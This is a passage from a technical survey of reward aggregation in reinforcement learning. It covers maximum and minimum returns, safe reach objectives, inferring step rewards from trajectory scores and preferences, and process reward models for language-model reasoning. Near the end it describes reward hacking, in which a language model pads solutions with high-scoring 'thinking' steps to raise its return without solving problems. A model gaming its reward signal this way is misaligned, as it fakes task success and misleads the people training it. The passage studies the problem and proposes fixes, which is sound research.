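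$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The first two terms in the brackets are the discounted sum applied to $r$ and the best return from $s'$. For any other aggregator $f$, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,f\big(r, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big) - Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

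and if $s'$ is terminal, the starting value $v_0$ takes the place of the maximum over actions.

Suppose the entry is 3, the reward is 2, the best entry at the next state is 6, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. With a discounted sum, the target is 7.4 and the entry rises to 5.2. With a discounted maximum, the target is max(2, 5.4) = 5.4 and the entry rises to 4.2. With an undiscounted minimum, the target is 2 and the entry falls to 2.5.

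For a return that needs a statistic, Tang and colleagues store the statistic $\tau(s,a)$ in the table. The function $U(r,\tau)$ updates the statistic with one more reward, and $g$ turns it into a return. The algorithm finds the next action $a^*$ for which $g(U(r,\tau(s',a')))$ is highest, and moves $\tau(s,a)$ towards $U(r,\tau(s',a^*))$. When it acts, it chooses the action with the highest $g(\tau(s,a))$.

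### From a list of rewards to a Bellman equation

The algorithm uses the Bellman equation for statistics given earlier, which follows from two definitions. Fix a policy, and suppose that both the policy and the environment are deterministic. Let $\text{gen}(s)$ be the list of rewards that the policy earns from $s$. This list is empty if $s$ is terminal, and otherwise consists of the first reward $r$ followed by $\text{gen}(s')$. Let $\text{agg}$ be the function that computes the statistic of a list. Its value is the starting value for the empty list, and $U(r, \text{agg}(x))$ for a reward $r$ followed by a list $x$.

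The statistic of a state is then $\tau_\pi(s) = \text{agg}(\text{gen}(s))$, and for a state that is not terminal

$$\tau_\pi(s) = \text{agg}\big(r, \text{gen}(s')\big) = U\big(r, \text{agg}(\text{gen}(s'))\big) = U\big(r, \tau_\pi(s')\big).$$

The three equalities use the definitions of $\text{gen}$, $\text{agg}$ and $\tau_\pi$, in that order. Functional programmers call this step "fusion". The same argument for state-action pairs gives the equation for the table $\tau(s,a)$.

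### When the equation has only one solution

If every trajectory ends, the true statistic solves this equation, but a learning algorithm could still settle on a different solution. Tang and colleagues rule this out when the update is a contraction:

$$d\big(U(r,\tau_1), U(r,\tau_2)\big) \le k\, d(\tau_1, \tau_2) \quad \text{for some } k < 1,$$

for every reward $r$ and all statistics $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The proof is the same as for the discounted sum, with $k$ in place of $\gamma$. The distance $d$ does not have to satisfy the triangle inequality, but it has to be 0 only between identical statistics. Otherwise two different solutions could have distance 0.

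The discounted maximum passes with $k = \gamma$, but the undiscounted maximum fails. In a loop of zero rewards, for example, every non-negative number solves $V = \max(0, V)$, which can mislead a learning agent. Suppose an agent can stay in a state for a reward of 0 or leave for a reward of 1, and every entry in its value table starts at 10 to encourage exploration. Leaving lowers the entry for leaving to 1. But staying has a target of max(0, 10) = 10, so its entry never changes and the agent stays forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, the entry for staying shrinks by a tenth at each update and falls below 1 after 22 updates, so the agent leaves.

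This solution changes the objective. With the same discount, a reward of 9 five steps away counts as 5.3, so the agent prefers an immediate reward of 6 even though the designer wanted the highest reward.

### Maximum-reward methods

Quah and Quek made the first attempt to learn an expected maximum in 2006. Their derivation exchanged the expectation and the maximum, according to *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024), so it gives a maximum of expected rewards instead.

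Later papers credit the discovery of this error to Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, although their preprint does not cite Quah and Quek. They propose the equation

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(r,\; \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big)\big].$$

This correctly takes the expectation over the next state outside the maximum. But $Q(s',a')$ is itself an expectation, and one line of the derivation moves that expectation inside the maximum without justification. The convergence proof is for an operator that also averages over next states before taking the maximum, giving $\max(r, \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')])$.

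In the earlier example of a 2 followed by 0 or 4, without discounting, the equation gives the correct value of 3 if chance decides the next state, while the operator gives 2. If the agent first reaches a single known state and chance acts only after that, the state's value is already the average, 2, so the equation also gives 2. In a deterministic environment, both formulas give the true maximum.

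Veviurko and colleagues show that the equation never overestimates the expected maximum but can still lead to the wrong policy. In their example, the agent first earns 6. One policy then earns 12 or 0, and the other earns 9 or 7, with equal probability in both cases. The expected maximum is 9 for the first policy and 8 for the second, but the equation gives 6 and 8, so the second policy is wrongly preferred.

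Their correction adds a number $y$ to the state, the highest reward so far, and learns

$$\hat v(s,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(y, \hat G)\big],$$

where $\hat G$ is the discounted maximum of the rewards still to come. At the start $y$ is 0, which is why the method assumes non-negative rewards. After a reward $r$, the new number is $y' = \max(r,y)/\gamma$, and the values satisfy

$$\hat v(s,y) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(y', \hat v(s',y')\big)\big].$$

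In the example without discounting, $y$ is 6 when the agent makes its choice, so the policies are correctly valued at 9 and 8. Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for discounting when comparing rewards from different times. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 6 becomes 6.67 one step later, because a reward at that step must exceed 6.67 to be worth more than 6 at the start.

The inner maximum makes the update a contraction with factor $\gamma$, even when outcomes are random. The correct $\hat v$ would satisfy the equation without it, since $\hat v(s',y')$ is at least $y'$ by definition, but so would a table of zeros.

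Nägele and colleagues need the same memory for this objective. Their method turns each increase of the maximum into an ordinary reward, whereas Veviurko and colleagues predict the final maximum directly. They also prove the formulas for adjusting a neural network's policy by gradient steps, and use them in PPO and TD3, two widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

### What the maximum changes in practice

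Gottipati and colleagues compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that optimizes the discounted maximum reward, on a 3-by-12 grid with gold mines where the agent has eleven moves. The bottom row yields a total of 27.5 with no single reward above 6, while the top row yields 26.8 but includes a reward of 9. In all ten runs, ordinary Q-learning took the bottom row and the modified version took the top row.

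The squares between the rows each carry a penalty of 8, which the maximum doesn't include. Every shortest route to the 9 takes eleven moves, so a shortest route that crosses a penalty square has the same discounted maximum as the route along the top row. A designer who wants the penalties to count has to add them to the objective.

They also applied the maximum to drug design, where an agent builds a molecule through a series of chemical reactions and only the best molecule along the way matters. On four of five measures, the best molecules it found scored slightly higher than those found by the same algorithm using a sum. For predicted activity against three HIV targets, the scores were 7.97 versus 7.89, 7.67 versus 7.55 and 9.20 versus 9.05. On the fifth measure, which rates how drug-like a molecule is, every method reached 0.948, the best score already present among the starting materials.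 The results were sensitive to the discount factor, and its best value differed between measures.

A maximum can also help when the designer only wants the agent to reach a goal. Veviurko and colleagues used a chain of five states with a reward of 1 for entering or staying in the last state and a smaller reward $x$ for the middle one. They randomly skipped some of the updates for the last state to imitate tasks in which the agent rarely sees the goal. The advantage of the maximum grew as they skipped more updates.

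For example, suppose $x$ is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and only one in ten goal updates takes effect. After 20 rounds, an algorithm that sums rewards values staying in the middle at 4.39 and staying at the goal at 1.9, although the true values are 5 and 10. An algorithm that takes the maximum has the correct values, 0.5 and 1, after one update of each.

In a simulated maze, a rolling ball received a reward only in every $k$-th cell on the way to the goal, with $k$ from 1 to 4. The maximum-reward versions of PPO and TD3 learned to reach the goal for every $k$, while the standard versions tended to get stuck when the rewarded cells were far apart. When random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own in the maze, TD3 with the augmented state still succeeded, but TD3 with the uncorrected equation was very inconsistent. On two tasks in which a robot arm must push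 or slide a puck to a target, the maximum-reward TD3 learned to succeed, while the standard version did not learn at all.

These comparisons measure how often the agent reached the goal, not how high its maximum or sum was. They support using a maximum as a training signal for goal-reaching tasks, but are not evidence that it would help when rewards matter at every step.

### Reaching a target while staying safe

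A maximum and a minimum together can express a task such as "reach the charger without touching a wall". Let $r$ be a number that is at least 0 exactly when the robot is at the charger, and $q$ a number that is at least 0 exactly when it is safe. Both can measure distances, so that $q = 3$ means the robot is 3 units from the nearest wall. Each time $t$ has a value, which is the smaller of $r$ at $t$ and the lowest $q$ up to $t$. The trajectory's score is the largest of these values. It is at least 0 exactly when the robot reaches the charger and has been safe until then.

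Either the robot uses its present position as the final one, which scores $\min(q, r)$, or it continues, which scores $\min(q, v')$, where $v'$ is the score of the rest. The better of the two is

$$v = \max\big(\min(q,r), \min(q,v')\big) = \min\big(q, \max(r, v')\big).$$

Suppose the robot passes through three positions with $(q, r)$ equal to (3, −4), (1, −1) and (2, 2). Working backward from the last position, the scores are 2, then min(1, max(−1, 2)) = 1, then min(3, max(−4, 1)) = 1. The robot succeeds, and its narrowest clearance on the way is 1. If it then hits a wall at a fourth position, with $q = -5$ and $r = -3$, the third position's score is still min(2, max(2, −5)) = 2, because the task was already complete.

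This aggregate is monotone, so a solver can work backwards when outcomes are certain. But loops cause the same problem as they do for the undiscounted maximum. If a robot stays forever in a safe place with $q = 3$ and $r = -1$, every number from −1 to 3 solves $v = \min(3, \max(-1, v))$. A solver that starts with 2 would keep that value, which wrongly indicates that the robot reaches the target.

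Sharpless, So and colleagues, in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, use a discounted version from earlier work on safe control:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min(r,q) + \gamma \min\big(q, \max(r, \max_a V(s'))\big).$$

For the robot in the loop, the only solution is the correct −1. The solution approaches the undiscounted value as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but it can be too pessimistic when $\gamma$ is lower. Suppose the target has a value of 2 and the robot is $n$ steps away, with $r = -4$ and ample clearance until it arrives. The equation gives $-4 + 6\gamma^n$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this is negative when the robot is four or more steps away, although the robot can reach the target. For $\gamma = 0.99$, it is negative only at 41 or more steps.

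### Combining several targets

Robots often have more than one target. The smallest of the values computed for each target is not generally the value of reaching them all, because the targets may require different actions. For example, a robot with enough battery for one trip may be able to reach either of two rooms but not both. The value for each room is then positive, and so is the minimum, even though the robot cannot reach both rooms.

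Sharpless and colleagues instead break such tasks, written in temporal logic, into a graph of simpler values. Suppose a robot must visit $a$ and $b$ in either order and always avoid a wall. The first stage is a single reach-while-safe problem with a new target:

$$\tilde r = \max\big(\min(r_a, V_b),\; \min(r_b, V_a)\big),$$

where $V_b$ is the value of visiting $b$ and staying safe from there, and $V_a$ is the same for $a$. The robot succeeds if it is at one target and can still complete the rest of the task. Each of these values depends in turn on the value of staying safe forever, so the graph contains four values.

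The robot keeps track of which targets remain, which is a finite memory like that of a reward machine. With $N$ targets there are $2^N - 1$ reach-while-safe values, or 1,023 for ten targets. Unlike a reward for completing the task, the distances give the robot a signal before it reaches a target.

Tasks that repeat forever, such as always returning to a charger, need a different equation, because the value of reaching the charger depends on being able to reach it again. The ordinary discounted equation is not guaranteed to be a contraction here, so Sharpless and colleagues introduce one that is. Their learning algorithm trains all the values in the graph together. They tested it in simulation and on teams of drones and a four-legged robot, and report that it outperformed existing methods. The theory assumes that each action has a known outcome.

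### Conditions on other aggregates

Two earlier approaches go beyond the maximum, but they exclude different objectives. A 2020 planning method by Wang and others covers returns that do not depend on the order of the rewards, such as the sum of the $k$ largest. Tang and colleagues point out that this excludes discounting. Cui and Yu's method allows discounting, but its recursion must track only the return itself and preserve the ordering of returns. It therefore covers the discounted maximum but not the second-largest reward, which meets Wang's condition. Wang's method is for deterministic systems, and Cui and Yu prove that simply replacing the sum with a maximum in the Bellman update works only in such systems.

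Tang and colleagues do not require the aggregate to be symmetric or to preserve order, so they can evaluate the mean, the variance and the Sharpe ratio of a fixed policy exactly. For choosing actions, they define an optimal policy as one whose statistic is at least as good as any other policy's from every state. They prove that its statistic satisfies the optimality equation, but such a policy may not exist when the statistic is the mean.

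In the earlier example, the agent earns 0 and then finishes with either one step worth 3 or two steps worth 2.5 each. The short finish is best from the later state but not from the start. For the step worth 0, the modified Q-learning update compares means of 1.5 and 5/3, and stores the larger as a count of 3 and a sum of 5. But at the later state, the agent compares 3 with 2.5 and takes the short finish, so it gets a mean of 1.5 instead of the 5/3 calculated from the stored values.

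The uniqueness theorem for the optimality equation does not help either. It requires contraction and a distance that respects the order of the statistics, meaning that if $\tau_2$ ranks between $\tau_1$ and $\tau_3$, it must be no farther from $\tau_1$ than $\tau_3$ is. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_3$ both be the statistic of [3], and let $\tau_2$ be that of [3, 3]. All three have the same mean, so $\tau_2$ ranks between the other two. Since $\tau_1$ and $\tau_3$ are identical, the distance from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ must be 0. Adding a reward of 0 to the front of both sequences changes their means to 1.5 and 2, but by contraction the distance must still be 0. Any distance that meets the conditions therefore fails to separate some different means, so the theorem cannot determine which is right.

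The Sharpe ratio fails in the same way. A clock fixes the problem for the mean in episodes of fixed length, but not for the Sharpe ratio, because the two sequences in its earlier counterexample, [1, 3] and [2, 6], have the same length.

A further weakness of the neural network versions, as Tang and colleagues write them, is that the training error depends only on the final return, not on the statistic. If a network outputs a count of 1 and a sum of 3 when the true values are 2 and 6, its error is zero because both pairs give a mean of 3. But its prediction becomes wrong when the algorithm adds any reward other than 3.

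When transitions are random, the recursion still holds for the probability distribution of the statistic under a fixed policy. Tang and colleagues leave open how to order such distributions and when the updates converge, so they offer no general guarantee for choosing actions. They acknowledge that their version of PPO, whose policy is random, optimises an aggregate of expected rewards instead of the expected aggregate, and argue that both can be useful. For the expected aggregate, they suggest learning the full distribution, which would evaluate a policy correctly. However, an agent maximising its best reward would still need access to its best reward so far.

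### Experiments with several aggregates

Tang and colleagues first used Q-learning on a 3-by-4 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, receives a small penalty that varies from square to square, and receives a positive reward in the bottom right corner. With the discounted maximum, the agent ignored the penalties and took a short path. With the discounted minimum, it avoided the steps with the largest penalties, and with the mean, it sought a high average reward per step. Each experiment ran for 10,000 steps with three random seeds, and all three seeds gave the same solution.

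They then trained TD3 with five aggregates on three simulated control tasks: landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), moving a one-legged robot forward (Hopper) and moving a four-legged one (Ant). Sums and maximums marked "discounted" use a discount factor of 0.99. The table shows typical behaviour over four seeds.

| Aggregate | Lunar Lander | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | smooth landing with little fuel | good overall | stable and efficient |
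| Discounted maximum | erratic thrust, hard landings | lunges and loses balance | runs too fast and rolls over |
| Minimum | cautious descent | applies no control and falls | stays low and collapses |
| Discounted sum plus discounted maximum | like the sum, slightly riskier | high peaks, sometimes falls | fast but unstable |
| Discounted sum minus variance | stays in the air | steady, slightly lower rewards | steady, longer episodes |

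The lander that never lands may be maximizing its objective, the discounted sum of rewards minus their variance. Suppose landing earns 100 on the last of 100 steps and every other step earns 0. The discounted sum is about 37, but the variance of the rewards is 99, so landing scores about −62. Hovering with a reward of 0 at every step scores 0, which is higher. The variance penalty can outweigh a single large reward, and in this task the reward for landing is one.

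The minimum has a similar side effect. Another step can lower a trajectory's minimum but never raise it, so falling early doesn't reduce the return unless the fall itself earns a low reward. This may partly explain why the Hopper falls early. The uniqueness theorem also doesn't apply to the undiscounted minimum, because taking the minimum leaves the difference between two low values unchanged.

In the last experiment, an agent divides money among 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, using data from 2006 to 2021, and tries to maximise the Sharpe ratio. The researchers train it on five years of data, evaluate it on the sixth year and test it on the seventh. They repeat this for ten overlapping periods, with five random seeds. One baseline is the method of Nägele and colleagues, and the other uses the differential Sharpe ratio, an approximation that turns the objective into a reward for each step.

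| Method | Sharpe ratio in the test years |
|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1.12 ± 0.92 |
| Nägele and colleagues | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 0.29 ± 1.22 |

The spreads are standard deviations across the five seeds. If the seeds are independent, the difference of 0.64 between the first two methods has a standard error of about 0.54 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 1.9. The difference from the third method is also about 1.2 standard errors, so the results are compatible with either a large advantage or none. Tang and colleagues also report that their method was the best or close to it in eight of the ten test years, but neighbouring periods share four of their five training years, so the ten results are not independent.

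They attribute the advantage to optimising the exact Sharpe ratio, and say that changing the rewards can misalign training with the objective. This is a fair criticism of the differential Sharpe ratio, but not of the method of Nägele and colleagues, whose rewards add up to the exact Sharpe ratio when there is no discounting and whose state includes the memory that the best choice can depend on. If the new method does perform better, this is more likely because its training signal is easier to learn from.

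## Estimating step values from scores of whole trajectories

The algorithms described so far receive a reward after every step. But a chess player learns only the result of the game, and someone watching a robot may know that a run went well without being able to score each movement. A designer who has only scores for whole trajectories must infer the step values, and can find out in the process whether suitable values exist.

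### Least squares for an additive return

Suppose that the return is an undiscounted sum. Let $y_i$ be the score of trajectory $i$, and let $n_i(t)$ be the number of times that transition $t$ occurs in it. The unknown step values $r(t)$ should then satisfy one linear equation per trajectory:

$$y_i = \sum_t n_i(t)\, r(t).$$

Scores usually contain errors, so no step values satisfy all the equations exactly. Least squares picks the values that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

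$$\min_r \sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_t n_i(t)\, r(t)\Big)^2.$$

In a discounted sum, an occurrence at time $k$ counts as $\gamma^k$ instead of 1. The problem stays linear as long as we know $\gamma$.

Suppose the can-collecting robot spends each period searching, waiting or recharging, and each activity always has the same value. A shift with two searches and a recharge scores 9, a shift with one of each scores 6, and a shift with one search and two waits scores 9. The only values that fit all three scores are 5 for searching, 2 for waiting and −1 for recharging.

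### Step values that fit equally well

The solution is often not unique. Two sets of step values fit the scores equally well if their difference adds up to 0 on every recorded trajectory. For example, if every shift had included exactly one recharge and two other activities, we could add 2 to the value of recharging and subtract 1 from the value of every other activity without changing any total.

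Some ambiguity remains even with perfect data. Suppose that every trajectory runs from the same start $s_0$ to the same terminal state, and that we know the score of every possible trajectory. Let $d$ be the difference between two sets of step values that both fit. Any two routes from $s_0$ to a state $s$ can have the same continuation, and $d$ adds up to 0 on both complete trajectories, so it has the same total on both routes. Call this total $\phi(s)$. One more transition, from $s$ to $s'$, changes the total from $\phi(s)$ to $\phi(s')$, so

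$$d(s, a, s') = \phi(s') - \phi(s), \qquad \phi = 0 \text{ at the start and at the end}.$$

Conversely, any such difference cancels along a complete trajectory, so the scores determine the step values up to a potential, the kind of function we saw in tasks where only the final position matters.

This ambiguity is harmless in the original environment, because every policy keeps the same expected return, but it can cause problems in other environments. Suppose the fitted values include an extra 10 for stepping into a doorway and −10 for stepping out. In a building where an episode can end in the doorway, the agent would go there to collect the 10.

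When the data has gaps, more sets of step values fit the scores. If the robot always delivers the coffee after fetching it, a score of 1 could mean 0.5 for each step, or 100 for fetching and −99 for delivering. A common tie-breaker is to choose the solution with the smallest sum of squared step values, which gives 0.5 each. But this is a convention, and an agent that later finds a way to fetch coffee repeatedly without delivering any will earn 0.5 for each fetch.

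### Swapping the remainders of two trajectories

One can test whether the scores are additive without fitting anything. Take two trajectories that reach the same state after $k$ steps. The first consists of a beginning $p$ and a remainder $x$, the second of a beginning $q$ and a remainder $y$. If the return is a discounted sum, then

$$u(p, x) + u(q, y) = u(p, y) + u(q, x),$$

because both sides equal $u(p) + u(q) + \gamma^k\,[u(x) + u(y)]$. The trajectories have to meet in the same state so that each remainder can follow either beginning. They have to meet after equally many steps so that the swap does not change the discount on the remainders.

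Suppose the two original trajectories score 7 and 5, and one of the swapped trajectories scores 9. If each score is a sum of step values, the other must score 7 + 5 − 9 = 3. If it scores 4 instead, no step values reproduce all four scores. Least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly and fits 7.25, 5.25, 8.75 and 3.75.

Human scores vary, so a small discrepancy is weak evidence against additivity. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 1, so a discrepancy of 1 is unremarkable. Averaging 16 ratings per trajectory reduces the discrepancy's standard deviation to 0.25, and a discrepancy of 1 would then be strong evidence against additivity.

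The maximum fails the test. If the beginnings have maximums of 5 and 1 and the remainders 6 and 2, the original trajectories score 6 and 2, but the swapped ones score 5 and 6. A product of positive step values fails too, although its logarithm passes.

If every possible swap passes, then suitable step values exist, provided that they can depend on the time. To construct them, choose a default remainder $x_s$ for each state and time, and score an unfinished history by the total it would get with that remainder. Armstrong's default policy served the same purpose. When transition $t$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ after history $h$, the payment is

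$$u(h, t, x_{s'}) - u(h, x_s).$$

If another history $h'$ reaches $s$ at the same time, the swap test guarantees that the transition has the same step value after $h'$. The step value therefore depends only on the transition and the time, and the step values over a whole trajectory add up to its score minus a constant.

A weaker version of the test needs only a ranking of trajectories. If returns are discounted sums and $x$ is better than $y$ after $p$, then $x$ must also be better than $y$ after $q$. A reversal rules out a discounted sum, whatever numbers are assigned to the ranked trajectories.

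### Additive scores in learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two runs than to score one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. The method assumes that each clip has a hidden total $R$, the sum of its step values, and that people prefer the first clip with probability

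$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If the estimated step values in two clips total 3 and 2, the estimated probability that a person prefers the first clip is 0.73. Allowing for a 10% chance that the person answers at random lowers this to 0.71. A neural network estimates the step values, and training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learns from the estimated values and produces new clips to compare.

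They left out discounting, and note in a footnote that this treats people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. That is not a strong assumption for two-second clips. Summing the step values is the more important assumption, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents the summed-reward model as the standard framework.

Comparisons contain less information than scores. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step value changes both totals equally and leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that adding a constant can reverse the task when episodes vary in length. Suppose each step towards a goal has a value of −1, so a route of 2 steps returns −2 and a route of 10 steps returns −10. If we add 2 to every step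 value, the routes return 2 and 10, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

If people never make mistakes, their comparisons reveal only the order of outcomes. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a sure 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. A person comparing outcomes prefers the win to 0 and 0 to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. Under the choice model above, inconsistent answers reveal how much the outcomes differ in value, because the probability of choosing one over another depends on that difference.

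### What people compare when they compare clips

Knox and colleagues also tested whether people judge clips by summed reward. Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When outcomes are certain, the regret of a clip from $s_0$ to $s_T$ is

$$V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big),$$

where $V^*$ is the best return available from a state. Suppose a robot is four steps from its goal and every step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, and with regret in place of summed reward, the model predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

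In the experiment, participants learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, including what every event was worth in dollars, and then compared pairs of short clips. The final data set contains 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The researchers scored each model's predictions on choices they had not used to fit it, and lower scores are better. Guessing scored 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57 for the choice the person made. Regret therefore predicts better than summed reward, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

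The regret model led agents to near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model when there were few comparisons to learn from, though both models did so with large sets. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, it did worse than an agent that moved at random.

Scoring clips by regret assumes that people know the best way to continue. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrongly believes that a robot leaving a grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to a treasure. This person prefers clips in which the robot moves left. An agent that knows the grid and interprets the choice as based on regret will infer that something at the left edge is valuable. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its summed reward plus $V(s_T)$, the person's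 own estimate of what will follow. The false belief then affects only $V$, so the step values stay correct. They prove that step values learned this way rank complete futures as the person does, if the person imagines the future consistently.

None of this is evidence against adding step values over a whole trajectory. Regret is also a sum with one term per step. Knox and colleagues note that it makes the same predictions as summed reward if outcomes are certain and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The mistake is to treat a clip as if nothing came after it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) agrees that regret fits human choices better, but describes summed reward as still appealing because it makes learning simpler.

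A designer who fits summed rewards to choices based on regret may learn the optimal advantage instead of the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. The optimal advantage of an action is how much it changes the best achievable return, and when outcomes are certain it equals $r + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. This is the reward plus a difference in potential, so by the earlier argument it ranks complete trajectories from the same start exactly as the reward does. But $V^*$ changes in a different environment, so the old advantages can mislead the agent there.

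### Spreading a final score over the steps

Armstrong's method gives the agent a reward after every step equal to the change in the expected final score. If nobody can calculate this expectation, a learned prediction can replace it. Suppose the coffee robot has a 0.2 chance of success at the start, 0.5 once it has the coffee and 1 when it delivers it. The rewards are 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to 0.8, the final score of 1 minus the initial expectation of 0.2.

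Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2023) estimates the chance that a language model's partial solution to a maths problem will lead to the right answer. It has a model complete the partial solution many times and counts how often the final answer is right. This requires no human judgement of the steps, but it takes a lot of computation. Even with eight completions, the estimate has a standard error of 0.18 when the true chance is 0.5.

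Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that these estimates do not measure whether a step is correct. A correct step gets a low score if the model cannot finish the problem from there, and a wrong step can get a high one if the model tends to recover. This is a defect if the purpose is to find the wrong step in a proof, but not if it is to help an agent succeed, because the estimates measure the agent's chance of success.

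Newer methods derive step rewards from the training objective. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), Process Reward Learning starts from an objective that also rewards variety in the model's output, and the ideal reward for each step under that objective is its advantage. The advantage is again a change in predicted return.

### Inferring which step was wrong

Jia and colleagues drop additivity and treat a solution as correct exactly when all its steps are correct. Let $p_t$ be the estimated probability that the first $t$ steps contain an error. The natural estimate of the probability that the whole solution contains an error is the largest $p_t$, and one can train these estimates using only whether final answers are right or wrong.

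In preliminary experiments this did not work. The last estimate covers the entire solution, so it can predict the final answer alone, and the model produced the same trivial value at all earlier steps. The researchers replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favours high estimates:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.87. The result approaches the maximum, 0.9, as $\alpha$ approaches 0, and the unweighted mean, 0.37, as $\alpha$ becomes very large. Every step keeps some weight, so the early steps always affect training.

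Jia and colleagues prove that, for small enough $\alpha$, the true labels are the only estimates that minimise the expected training error. The proof assumes that correct beginnings appear in successful solutions often enough, because a correct beginning that never leads to a right answer looks the same as a mistake in the training data. The theorem also assumes that a solution is labelled wrong exactly when some step is wrong. The experiments instead label solutions by their final answers, which can be right even when a step is wrong. Jia and colleagues nevertheless report that their method finds errors better than earlier methods trained on final answers.

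### Combining the scores of reasoning steps

A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a solution, usually by the probability that the step is correct. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the state of a language model as the problem and all the steps so far. Solutions that begin differently therefore never reach the same state, which leaves no pairs for the swap test to compare. Any score for complete solutions can be written as a sum of step values, because each step value can depend on the whole history.

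The choice of aggregator still matters because the step scores are already fixed and were not fitted to any total. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6 ranks above one with five steps at 0.8 if the scores are multiplied (about 0.54 versus 0.33), but below it if the minimum is used (0.6 versus 0.8).

| Rule | 0.95, 0.95, 0.6 | Five steps at 0.8 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
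| Sum | 2.5 | 4.0 | second |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.80 | first |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.8 | second |
| Product | 0.54 | 0.33 | first |

The product has the clearest interpretation. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the previous ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses these conditional probabilities to calculate how likely each step is to be the first error. For the first solution, the probability is 0.05 for step one, 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 for step two and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.4 ≈ 0.36 for step three, which leaves 0.54 for no error.

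The interpretation depends on accurate scores. If a model gives even obviously correct steps only 0.98, the product of the step scores for a flawless 50-step solution is 0.36, while the minimum score is 0.98 regardless of the number of steps.

Process reward models first proved useful for choosing among many solutions written by a language model. Cheng and colleagues report that earlier work, including Math-Shepherd, typically ranked solutions by their lowest step score. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares ranking by the product, minimum, maximum and mean of the step scores. The maximum did poorly, as one would expect, since a good step does not make up for a wrong one. The mean did best, slightly ahead of the minimum. The paper adopts the minimum anyway because a single error invalidates a proof, but this does not explain why the mean did better.

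### Why a sum fails in training

Selection works with a fixed set of solutions, but in reinforcement learning the language model can change what it writes, including the number of steps, to raise its score. It may then get a high score without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues argue that the usual discounted sum encourages this because each additional step can increase the return.

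In one training run they describe, a solution opened with three steps of general thinking, which got high scores, and continued with six steps of actual work, some of them wrong. When the step scores were summed, training made the thinking steps more likely and the wrong steps less likely, so the model could improve its return by thinking about the problem without ever solving it.

Their alternative maximises the expected minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the minimum as its return, and later steps get 0. To avoid rewriting the training code, they replace each score $r_i$ by

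$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and add up the results as usual. With $T = 0.1$, the scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6 become 0.03, 0.03 and 0.57. Their sum is 0.62, close to the minimum.

If all scores are positive, the rule can give a worse step a higher return than a better one. Suppose the first step scores 0.6, and the second can score 0.8 or 0.5. The 0.8 is better because it keeps the minimum at 0.6. But it comes after the worst step and gets a return of 0, while the 0.5 is itself the worst step and gets 0.5, so training would favor the 0.5. With the smooth version, the returns are 0.10 for the 0.8 and 0.37 for the 0.5, so the order is still wrong. The problem does not arise if wrong steps have negative scores, as they do in the example from Cheng and colleagues. Rewarding each step by the change in the running minimum, which is 0 for the 0.8 and −0.1 for the 0.5, gives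 the right order whether wrong steps have positive or negative scores.

### Results with the minimum

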